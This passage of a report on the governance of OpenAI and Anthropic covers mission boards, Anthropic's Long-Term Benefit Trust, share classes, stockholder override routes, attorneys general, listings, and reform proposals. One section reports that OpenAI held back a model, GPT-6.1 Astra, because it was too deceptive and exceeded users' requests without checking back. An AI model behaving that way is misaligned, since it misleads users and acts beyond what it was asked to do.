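| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
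| A second director serves only the Foundation | To be determined (this was before Christiano's appointment) |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | To be determined |

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

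It is not clear who made the final decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it to OpenAI, and a manager gave the public explanation. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership could have made the decision alone while the committee observed, or the committee could have ordered it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part. He approves of the result but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

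If management shelved the model, the episode is little evidence about guardians, because no one overruled the executives. If the committee shelved it, this would be the most prominent known use of its power. Investors had no vote in either case, though it is unclear whether the decision hurt them. Businesses may not want to pay for a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so an ordinary board might have held it back too.

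### Who can enforce the mission

Enforcing OpenAI Group's mission falls mainly to the two attorneys general, because the public can't sue and large stockholders may profit if the company neglects that mission. The Delaware Department of Justice says that Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

The attorneys general can act in two ways. First, charity law lets them challenge the Foundation's directors for breaching their duties. Not For Private Gain thinks this applies if the directors fail to remove company directors who undermine the mission, or if the committee fails, for commercial reasons, to stop a dangerous release. Second, the attorneys general can enforce the conditions. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that they reserved the right to go to court. Under California's memorandum, disputes go to a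 state court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent.

The memorandum also requires members of a Foundation committee to be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a material reduction in its own Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. The coalition concluded that the attorneys general now have power over less of OpenAI's business than before, but might supervise it more actively.

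How hard the attorneys general would push is uncertain. The memorandum begins by praising the jobs and economic activity that OpenAI brings to California, and its first condition is that both headquarters stay in the state. Pennsylvania's attorney general once stopped the sale of Hershey when a town's jobs were at risk. An official who wants OpenAI to keep growing in California may hesitate to demand that it slow down, and that hesitation would serve investors better than the mission.

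Musk tried to enforce the mission without the attorneys general. His suit alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed its founding purpose by turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) quotes the accusation that Altman "stole a charity". OpenAI replied that Musk, who runs the competitor xAI, wanted revenge. Musk asked for Altman to be replaced and for the business to pay the nonprofit up to $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026).

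Investors would have borne most of that payment. Since the Foundation owned 26 percent of the business, the cost to everyone else at the October 2025 stakes would have been

0.74 × $180 billion ≈ $133 billion.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, so Altman kept his job and the business kept its money. The attorneys general can still enforce their own conditions.

### The planned share listing

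On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission but had made no final decision about timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI's losses were widening, and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. A company in that position needs investors' money, which gives investors leverage that Class N shares can't remove.

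Outside investors can't learn from a confidential filing how much control they will have. OpenAI says publicly that the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that this power, and the committee's contractual rights, will survive a listing. OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's approval to give new shareholders a vote on directors, and the attorneys general would get advance notice of any change that ended the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. A public prospectus would also have to disclose what the directors own and are paid.

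A listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and the mission, because owning $2 million of stock would then be enough. But it could weaken the Foundation's financial reason to protect shareholders. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake from 26 percent to 15 percent, a $10 billion mistake would cost it $1.5 billion instead of $2.6 billion, and it would still appoint the whole board.

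## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its public shareholders

Anthropic sold shares to the public before OpenAI did, and the people who bought them can't choose any director on their own. Two other groups choose the board. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The other is Anthropic's seven founders, who each own shares worth billions of dollars.

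### What the Trust does

The Trust grew out of a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021. By 2023, when the committee was first due to elect a director, the company had turned it into a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to make sure the company responsibly balances this purpose with the interests of its stockholders and the people it affects.

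When Anthropic announced the Trust, it expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether executives have enough reason to test new models for catastrophic risks before rushing them to market. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. They also receive advance notice of certain steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger rights. OpenAI can't sell its business without the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. If Anthropic's directors go ahead with something the trustees oppose, the trustees can only replace them. Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that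 he had not seen any explicit requirement that even the board decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, they choose by majority vote and must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Frazier called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

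The Trust's membership has already changed almost completely. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one left from 2023. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had welcomed to the Trust in January, was no longer listed. At least nine people have therefore held the five seats in little more than three years. Fried warned that a structure like this must work with successors nobody has met yet, and the warning applies to Anthropic sooner than it did to Ben & Jerry's.

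None of the four trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher. The original trustees included one, Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Investors may find that reassuring, since experienced administrators seem less likely to take a drastic step on their own, but they may also be less likely to notice a technical danger that management has missed.

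The Trust holds a single share, which pays nothing and which it cannot sell. In its listing filing, Anthropic wrote that it had designed the arrangements to "minimize" the trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance.

### The kill switch of 2023

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend it. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' agreement, which the article describes as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees".

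The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that it would need to make fewer corrections as it gained experience, and that the decisions would matter more as its technology became more important.

A kill switch that lets investors remove the trustees' powers can restrain the trustees even if investors never use it. Suppose the trustees want directors who will withdraw Anthropic's best-selling model for a year. Instead of only having to convince themselves, the trustees have to consider whether the plan would anger enough investors to end the Trust. They might then explain the danger to the largest investors first, or settle for a shorter delay. This is why Fried and Reiter were more favorable to Anthropic's structure than to OpenAI's.

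The same threat would work against a justified delay. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an effective altruism forum, raised this worry before the Trust's terms were public. If a few large investors could easily assemble the required votes, the trustees could do only what those investors tolerated.

The size of the supermajority determines which worry is more realistic. If overriding the trustees takes 60 percent of the votes, they need the support of more than 40 percent to be safe, but if it takes 85 percent, they need only a little more than 15 percent. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki, whose entries an AI model checks against their sources, listed an 85 percent threshold for one route. The other route depended on 75 percent of the voting common stock held by the founders. If these figures are right, the Trust was hard to override even before the listing, and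 the founders were already central to overriding it.

In 2023 Anthropic also created a board seat for its newer investors to elect, so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future". Yasmin Razavi held that seat in early October 2026. The listing ended this arrangement, and a general shareholder vote, in which the founders have a majority, now fills all three seats that the Trust doesn't.

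### Five classes of shares

Anthropic had five classes of common stock when it listed:

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | Does it carry a claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9 percent of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
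| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | The Trust's directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Before Anthropic filed publicly, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that extra votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Class F insulates them thoroughly, because issuing more stock can't dilute it and, according to Lichtenberg, each founder can keep a say in how the class votes even after giving away 98 percent of their shares.

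The founders do plan to give most of their stock away. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at $83 each, and has pledged to donate 80 percent of their Anthropic stock. He also describes a block of 846.8 million shares as about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The founders' combined stake is then about

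7 × 240 million ÷ 17 billion ≈ 10 percent.

If the founders keep their pledge and sell nothing else, their stake will fall from about 10 percent to about 2 percent. Their votes will not change. A decision that destroys $10 billion of Anthropic's value would cost them about $1 billion today but only $200 million after the gifts. They would still be very rich, but their financial interest in the company would be much closer to a mission guardian's than to an ordinary founder's.

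The founders may regain some of the votes attached to shares they donate. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable agreements under which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of charitable stockholders.

### Who could remove a director?

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the Trust fills three of its four board seats by itself. It also nominates someone for the fourth, the seventh director's seat, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can join or be removed. Anthropic expects the founders to control this committee. Nasdaq allows that because it treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need independent directors to oversee nominations.

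Suppose investors are furious with one director and every Class A vote goes against that person, while the founders' company uses its Class F share in the director's defense. The result depends on the seat:

| Seat | Who can remove the director | What the Class A holders achieve |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three the Trust fills alone | The Trust | Nothing, because they have no vote on the seat |
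| One of the three filled by general vote | The founders' company | They lose by 49.9 percent to 50.1 |
| The seventh | The Trust, if the nominating committee consents | Nothing, because they have no vote on the seat |

Class A holders can win a general vote if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, because its votes are then divided in the same way as the Class A votes. They can also win one after the share disappears, which happens once fewer than three founders have belonged to their company for 90 days. Public investors could then elect three of the seven directors, one short of a majority.

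The Trust's majority is also weaker than it sounds, because the Trust can replace only three of the seven directors at will. The founders can replace another three, and replacing the seventh requires both to agree. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

This makes a repeat of OpenAI's 2023 crisis unlikely. Dismissing Amodei would presumably take four votes on a full board. If the three directors elected by the general vote supported him, all four Trust directors would have to vote against him, including one the founders' side had accepted. OpenAI's directors didn't need the consent of anyone close to the chief executive.

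An empty seat weakens the Trust further. In early October 2026, loops noted that one of the Trust's four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left the Trust with three of the six directors, and under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees gave up the board majority that Anthropic had created the Trust to hold.

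### Who can override the Trust now?

Loops had also criticized the secrecy of the Trust's agreement, which left outsiders to guess how anyone might end it. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published the agreement as an exhibit to its filing, along with the founders' agreement, so buyers could read the terms.

Mowshowitz reads that October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E shares have a vote. Employees who join a competitor lose those shares, so a researcher who leaves for a rival because Anthropic has become careless would no longer have a say in the Trust's future.

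The kill switch therefore still seems to exist, but investors can't use it alone. Under any rule that counts general votes, they now need the founders' support, because all other stockholders together have at most 49.9 percent of those votes. A separate vote of Class A shares could let investors act independently, but Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

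Fried and Reiter wrote before this structure was public. They counted Anthropic's guardians as only partly insulated because a large enough group of investors could remove them. By their test, the trustees now look fully insulated from public investors.

Their favorable verdict still holds for the danger that worried them most. If the trustees tried to do something ruinous, the founders and employees could stop them, and both groups would have money at stake. Employees would also have a more orderly way to resist than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, who could only threaten to leave. Public investors would benefit from this resistance, although they would have no part in it.

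The verdict doesn't hold if the founders and the trustees agree. Suppose both decide to keep a lucrative model off the market for two years because they think it is too dangerous. Investors who disagree can't replace the directors or end the Trust. They can still sue, and the listing has made suing much cheaper, but the law strongly protects directors of a public benefit corporation in making this kind of choice. The delay would fulfill the mission, so it wouldn't be a failure in Fried and Reiter's sense, but investors could lose as much money as in a crisis.

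The founders' votes also pose a risk to Anthropic's mission. If the founders become less careful about it, the trustees can object and replace three directors. But the founders may be able to overrule them, and even remove their powers, with the help of employees whose savings depend on the share price. Many of those employees joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, so they might not side with the founders.

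The balance will change as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone, because its share does not expire. The founders' part in the override may then pass to other people or disappear. If it disappears, the trustees will have the most freedom after everyone who designed the Trust has left and can no longer restrain them.

### What Anthropic told its buyers

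Anthropic was open about this. On the first page of its filing, it called its governance "novel" and set out what it must balance as a public benefit corporation. The filing also included risk factors about governance and warnings about catastrophic risks to humanity.

Buyers could also see one large cost of the mission in advance. The block of 846.8 million shares that Lichtenberg describes belongs to Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price it was worth

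846.8 million × $83 ≈ $70.3 billion.

Those shares reduce everyone else's portion of the company's profits, but investors knew about them and could pay less for their own. They can't do the same for a future decision to delay a model, because nobody knows whether it will happen or what it would cost.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also reports that the company would slow AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to make AI that speeds up AI research. Investors could reasonably conclude that Anthropic is unlikely to stop development while its competitors continue, which would be the costliest safety measure.

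If Mowshowitz is right about the tone, Anthropic may intend to give up little for safety, which would reassure investors but worry the public. Or it may be ready to give up a lot, and investors who bought its shares may have paid too much. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

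A takeover offer would be one such test. Gadinis pointed to Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. Anthropic's directors can turn down such an offer for the sake of the mission. Even if they accepted one, the founders could vote it down, so public shareholders can't count on selling to the highest bidder.

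A public listing will at least make Anthropic easier to monitor. Gadinis expects investors to ask many questions, and Anthropic to answer them partly because it wants their confidence. In ordinary times, this scrutiny may restrain management more than the Trust does, since it doesn't depend on anyone removing a director.

### What the price can show

Anthropic and some of its existing stockholders sold 980 million shares in the initial offering:

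980 million × $83 ≈ $81.3 billion.

About $2 billion of this went to the existing holders. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) called the sum a record. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic, and seven business partners bought $26 billion of Class N stock.

The structure didn't keep investors away, but heavy demand doesn't rule out a governance discount. A discount is the difference between what investors paid and what they would have paid for the same company with an ordinary board, which can't be observed because no such company exists. At $83 a share and roughly 17 billion shares, the offering valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. But the business had also grown quickly, and Mowshowitz reports that its revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter alone.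 Investors might have paid $83 in spite of the Trust, because of it or without thinking about it.

The prices of the two share classes are better evidence. The business partners paid $83 a share for Class N stock, which has no general votes, and the public paid the same for Class A stock, which does. This suggests that a Class A vote was worth very little, which makes sense if the founders win every contested vote. The comparison is imperfect because Class N shares generally become Class A when their holders sell them to an unrelated buyer, and because the partners also do business with Anthropic. It also can't show whether investors paid less because of the Trust, which affects both classes equally.

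Trading since the listing is no more informative. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.91 on the second, after falling almost to the offering price. The rules for choosing directors were the same on both days. A discount of a few percent for governance is very hard to detect when the price can fall by a fifth for other reasons.

Analysts treated governance as a risk before the public filing. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and expected the filing to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard, with much more room to fall than to rise. The main unknowns were whether the founders would get control through unequal votes and whether the Trust would keep its status. Both happened, but a scorecard doesn't measure how much governance lowered the price investors were willing to pay.

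Lichtenberg writes that large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years but keep buying shares in technology companies that have them. He cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference doesn't mean that giving shareholders little power makes a company successful, because founders of very promising companies can insist on keeping control and investors will still want to buy. Anthropic had the same bargaining power, and most of the companies in Ritter's data had nothing like its Trust.

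Most other listed public benefit corporations are no better comparisons. Ortutay's examples, the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, are all far smaller than Anthropic.

### Leverage without votes

The largest outside stockholders, Amazon and Google, have almost no votes because they hold Class N stock. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, before counting the banks' extra shares. Like several other Class N holders, both also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts give them influence that their shares don't.

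Google is the clearest case of an investor with financial leverage over Anthropic. After buying about $10 billion of stock in the private sale, it could still provide up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions. Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets, though Anthropic blacked out the targets. If the directors delayed a model for safety reasons and revenue fell short, Anthropic might lose access to some of that money. No public shareholder has a comparable way to penalize a delay.

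Broadcom has a different kind of protection, in contract terms that make certain failures expensive whether or not it has a board seat. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the rent on its chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13 percent.

Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't mean that suppliers have used them to put pressure on Anthropic. For now the company can also afford some independence. It kept about $117 billion from the listing and private sale after costs, while $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026:

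$117 billion ÷ $70.7 billion ≈ 1.7.

The new money would therefore cover about 20 months of payments at that rate, even if Anthropic earned nothing. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It will need a great deal of revenue or new financing to meet them, and the trustees can't provide either. A director who wants to slow the company down will have to explain how it would pay for capacity it has already ordered.

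### What the Trust has done so far

Most of the Trust's visible work is appointing directors. In October 2026, the directors it had appointed were Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. They resemble the experienced executives whom Microsoft's chief executive favored for OpenAI's board after OpenAI's crisis. Investors would probably have accepted all three, which may help explain why the Trust has had no public conflict with investors.

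Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and management. Private advice can matter a lot, but outsiders can't tell how often the company follows it.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked the development of more powerful models to safety measures. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outpaced the necessary safeguards. According to one longtime critic, employees said more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast like Ulysses, so that they could not give in to later temptation.

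Anthropic dropped its strictest promise, its unilateral commitments to pause, in February 2026. Zinner dates the Trust's full power, the right to elect four of the seven directors, to the same month.

The promise had become far more expensive to keep. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made it in 2023 and $965 billion in May 2026. A pause that reduced the company's value by 10 percent would have cost investors about $400 million in 2023 and $96.5 billion in 2026.

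Trustees who objected could have replaced directors who supported the change, but the board's later membership gives no sign that they did. The director who left in May apparently had a conflict of interest, and loops describes the departure as a resignation.

The trustees may have agreed with the decision. If a company pauses alone, less careful rivals may overtake it, so the trustees could have concluded that the old promise would no longer make anyone safer. They may instead have had doubts but decided that a fight with the founders was not worth it, or that they would lose. Critics who expect mission boards to do too little would predict the second explanation, but outsiders cannot tell from the Trust's inaction which is correct.

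The episode is also a poor test of whether the Trust endangers investors. Keeping the commitment could have cost them tens of billions of dollars, so they had no reason to use the kill switch when it was dropped. In a real test, the trustees would insist on something that both investors and the founders opposed.

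## Proposals for making mission boards answerable

Public investors can't remove the people who choose most of Anthropic's directors, or those who choose all of OpenAI's. Reformers disagree about whether this is a fault. Some fear that these guardians will do too much and would give investors a limited check on them, while others fear that they will do too little and would tie them more closely to the mission or involve the government. Proposals that reduce one of these risks often increase the other.

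### A limited check for investors

Fried and Reiter favor a kill switch, which makes guardians less likely to do too much but more likely to do too little. How well it works depends on whose votes count. When Fried and Reiter wrote, Anthropic's seven founders appeared to own about 13 percent of the company between them. Suppose founders with 13 percent of the votes support the guardians, and the kill switch needs 85 percent. The other stockholders have 87 percent, so nearly all of them would have to agree:

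85 ÷ 87 ≈ 98 percent.

Fried and Reiter expected a listing to dilute the founders and make the switch easier to use, but Anthropic's founders held just over half of the general votes after the listing. A company could exclude founders' votes from the count, but a few large funds might then be able to threaten the guardians over a justified delay.

Before its listing, Anthropic also had a milder check. Under its charter, certain decisions might need approval from either a director elected by investors or at least 61 percent of the board. The Trust's four directors made up only 57 percent of a seven-member board, so they would have needed to persuade at least one colleague. Such a rule makes a sudden, drastic step harder without letting investors dismiss anyone. But the list of decisions was private, and Fried and Reiter point out that if it was long enough, the Trust's directors could have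 blocked major decisions but not made them.

Fixed terms work more slowly. Ben & Jerry's new owner limited directors to nine years, and Anthropic's trustees serve renewable one-year terms. A term limit eventually removes a guardian who has gone astray, but if the other guardians choose the successor, investors may get someone just like the last. *Amoral Drift* suggests that one-year terms may be too short for trustees to feel like "virtual owners" of the company, as directors of successful foundations do. Long terms that can't be renewed might work better. If five trustees each served ten years and one left every two years, they would have time to learn the business and wouldn't need to please anyone to keep their seats.

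Boards could also be required to give advance notice of mission decisions that will cost investors money. A waiting period would have slowed OpenAI's directors in 2023. A similar rule required Anthropic to give its Trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. But notice gives opponents time to organize, and a decision to stop a dangerous model can't wait. A workable rule might let guardians stop a release at once but require them to explain the decision to all stockholders before extending the delay beyond 30 days.

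### Setting the price in advance

OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, at up to 100 times their money for some. Under a cap, investors know in advance how much of the company's success they are giving up, and they have less reason to push for risk. Suppose a fund invests $100 million with a cap of ten times its money. If a cautious strategy would already bring the fund $1 billion, it gains nothing more from a reckless one that might have brought it $5 billion without the cap.

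A cap therefore helps against boards that give way to investors, at least once the company is successful enough for the cap to matter. It doesn't protect investors from guardians who ruin the company, because it limits only gains. It also makes raising money harder when competitors sell ordinary shares. OpenAI said that its caps no longer made sense in "a world of many great AGI companies". In a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Not For Private Gain replied that dropping them would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth from the public to investors.

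Legal scholars have also designed debt that makes it expensive for a company to abandon its mission. *Amoral Drift* describes two kinds. Dorothy Lund's "corporate social responsibility bonds" don't have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals. Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean's "flexible low yield paper" is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders give up the mission. Suppose a company whose stock is worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion this way, with a loan that would convert into 5 percent of the company. If the company abandoned its mission, existing stockholders would give up about $5 billion of stock to cancel a $1 billion debt, a net loss of about $4 billion. The company could also use the borrowed cash to pay employees and suppliers, and so give them fewer shares.

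*Amoral Drift* argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of willing lenders, partly because private companies can't sell such debt to the general public. Listing may have eased that difficulty for Anthropic, but an AI developer needs tens of billions of dollars, and few people lend on that scale without expecting a normal return. Someone would also have to decide when a company had abandoned its mission.

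### Tying directors to the mission

Replacing directors who neglect a mission achieves little if the law allows their successors to make the same choice. *Not For Private Gain* made this argument in its 2025 letter, noting that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally have to balance the mission against profit, whoever appoints them. It asked for a charter that put OpenAI's mission above all other interests. It also asked that either the nonprofit have enough power to enforce this duty, including by firing directors and executives, or the charter create another independent means of enforcement.

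OpenAI's charter now puts the mission first in decisions about safety and security, and the Foundation can dismiss directors. Anthropic's directors may weigh profit even when deciding whether a model is safe enough. Extending OpenAI's rule to more decisions and companies would help against boards that do too little for the mission, but it would remove the little legal protection investors have against boards that go too far in pursuing it.

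Not For Private Gain also wants the Foundation to have more directors of its own. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that because so many of them also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Nine directors appear to serve on both boards. If OpenAI only added newcomers, cutting the nine to a quarter of the seats, the upper limit that the Danish evidence favors, would take a Foundation board of

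9 ÷ 0.25 = 36 members.

Several directors would have to give up one of their two seats. Complete separation would go too far, because directors need to understand the business they oversee.

Independent directors also need resources and information. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to report how much money, staff and access to its technology the Safety and Security Committee receives, using figures that outsiders can follow over time. It has also asked OpenAI to publish the documents that define the committee's powers, and to disclose when the committee has used those powers and whether it reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Investors would benefit too, as they did when Anthropic published its Trust's agreement. But publication gives nobody new power, and guardians who expect every dispute to become public may avoid starting one.

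Pay is harder to change. A company could give directors a fixed fee, as Danish foundations do, but employees and executives would still own shares. *Amoral Drift* observes that people who earn only a salary tend to prefer a stable employer to a risky strategy. But an AI company that stopped offering stock could lose researchers to competitors that still did. If a company ties pay to safety goals instead, the chapter proposes that an outside body like Anthropic's Trust judge the results. Experience with similar schemes is discouraging, as the chapter cites research by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett showing that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets in their pay plans.

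Helen Toner called for independent audits in April 2024, five months after she left OpenAI's board. OODA Loop reports that she wanted "AI auditors" to examine companies' work so that they "aren't just grading their own homework". An auditor could tell part-time directors whether managers had described a model's dangers accurately. OpenAI's directors had come to doubt that their managers did so. Audits might also protect investors, because a board that needed an outside opinion before imposing a long delay would find it harder to act on a mistaken fear or a personal grudge. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may hesitate to displease it, and can examine only what the company agrees to show.

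Finally, someone other than a stockholder could have standing to sue to enforce the mission. Not For Private Gain wrote in 2025 that no reported case showed a stockholder enforcing a PBC's public mission. Anthropic's Trust would be a natural place to start. It is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries to defend it, so its creator names someone who can. Anthropic could extend the right to enforce the Trust beyond itself and its large stockholders to a body with no stake in its profits, such as a university. Letting anyone sue would invite abuse by competitors, and OpenAI has accused Elon Musk of such abuse. Naming a single body would avoid this, although the company would probably choose one it expected to be friendly.

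### Bringing in the government

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could supervise OpenAI more closely. Not For Private Gain has urged them to study the company's first annual report on its mission, which was due in late 2026. Fried and Reiter suspect that such officials may lack "the will, the means or the political clout" to protect the public. A bigger budget would give them only the means. Charity law covers OpenAI's Foundation but gives the attorneys general no direct authority over a PBC's board that puts profit ahead of its mission. Anthropic's Trust is not a charity, so they have no comparable authority over it.

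A government could instead put its own people on the board. In the 1970s, the law professor Christopher Stone proposed public directors for large companies. Congress had already tried the idea at Comsat, a private satellite company it created in 1962. The president appointed three of Comsat's 15 directors. Three directors can ask questions and report what they learn, but the other 12 can outvote them.

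A "golden share" is stronger, because it lets a government veto certain decisions without owning much of the company. The United States took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. Within months, officials used it to stop U.S. Steel from winding down work at an Illinois plant. At an AI company, a golden share could let the government block the release of models above some level of danger. The main objection, which the steel case illustrates, is that a government may use its veto to protect jobs or to win a race with another country, rather than to improve safety. Investors would have no more control over these officials than they have over guardians.

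Toner and Tasha McCauley, who also voted to dismiss Sam Altman, had once thought OpenAI could govern itself, but they concluded that reforming boards would not be enough. They wrote in *The Economist* that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Business Insider, *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern*, 2024). They added that without outside oversight it would "end up unenforceable", according to TIME (2024). A Lawfare article about Altman's dismissal also called meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera", and *Amoral Drift* ends by advising citizens who believe AI is a serious threat not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

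Toner and McCauley had lost a boardroom fight, so they had some reason to blame the system rather than their own tactics. But they acknowledged the weakness of their proposal, which is that badly designed laws can burden small companies and protect large ones from competition, and the companies may end up shaping the rules. A federal advisory board on AI safety, announced the month before their article appeared, had 22 members, including Altman and the heads of Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

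### What California and the EU require of a board

California and the European Union have adopted binding rules for the most advanced AI models, but neither requires a company to have a mission board or directors whom investors can't remove.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company chooses those practices and could give the final decision on a release to the board, a committee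 or the chief executive.

Under the law, employees who work on the most serious safety risks must have an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The law's only specific rule about directors is that the company must share these reports with them and its officers at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the law doesn't entitle them to the reports. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who serve on OpenAI's safety committee but not on the company's board, would have to rely on their rights as observers to see them.

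A company must also follow its own framework. If it doesn't, the attorney general, and nobody else, can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company that earns $1 billion a month from a model, that is about 43 minutes of revenue:

$1 billion ÷ (30 × 24 × 60 minutes) ≈ $23,150 a minute.

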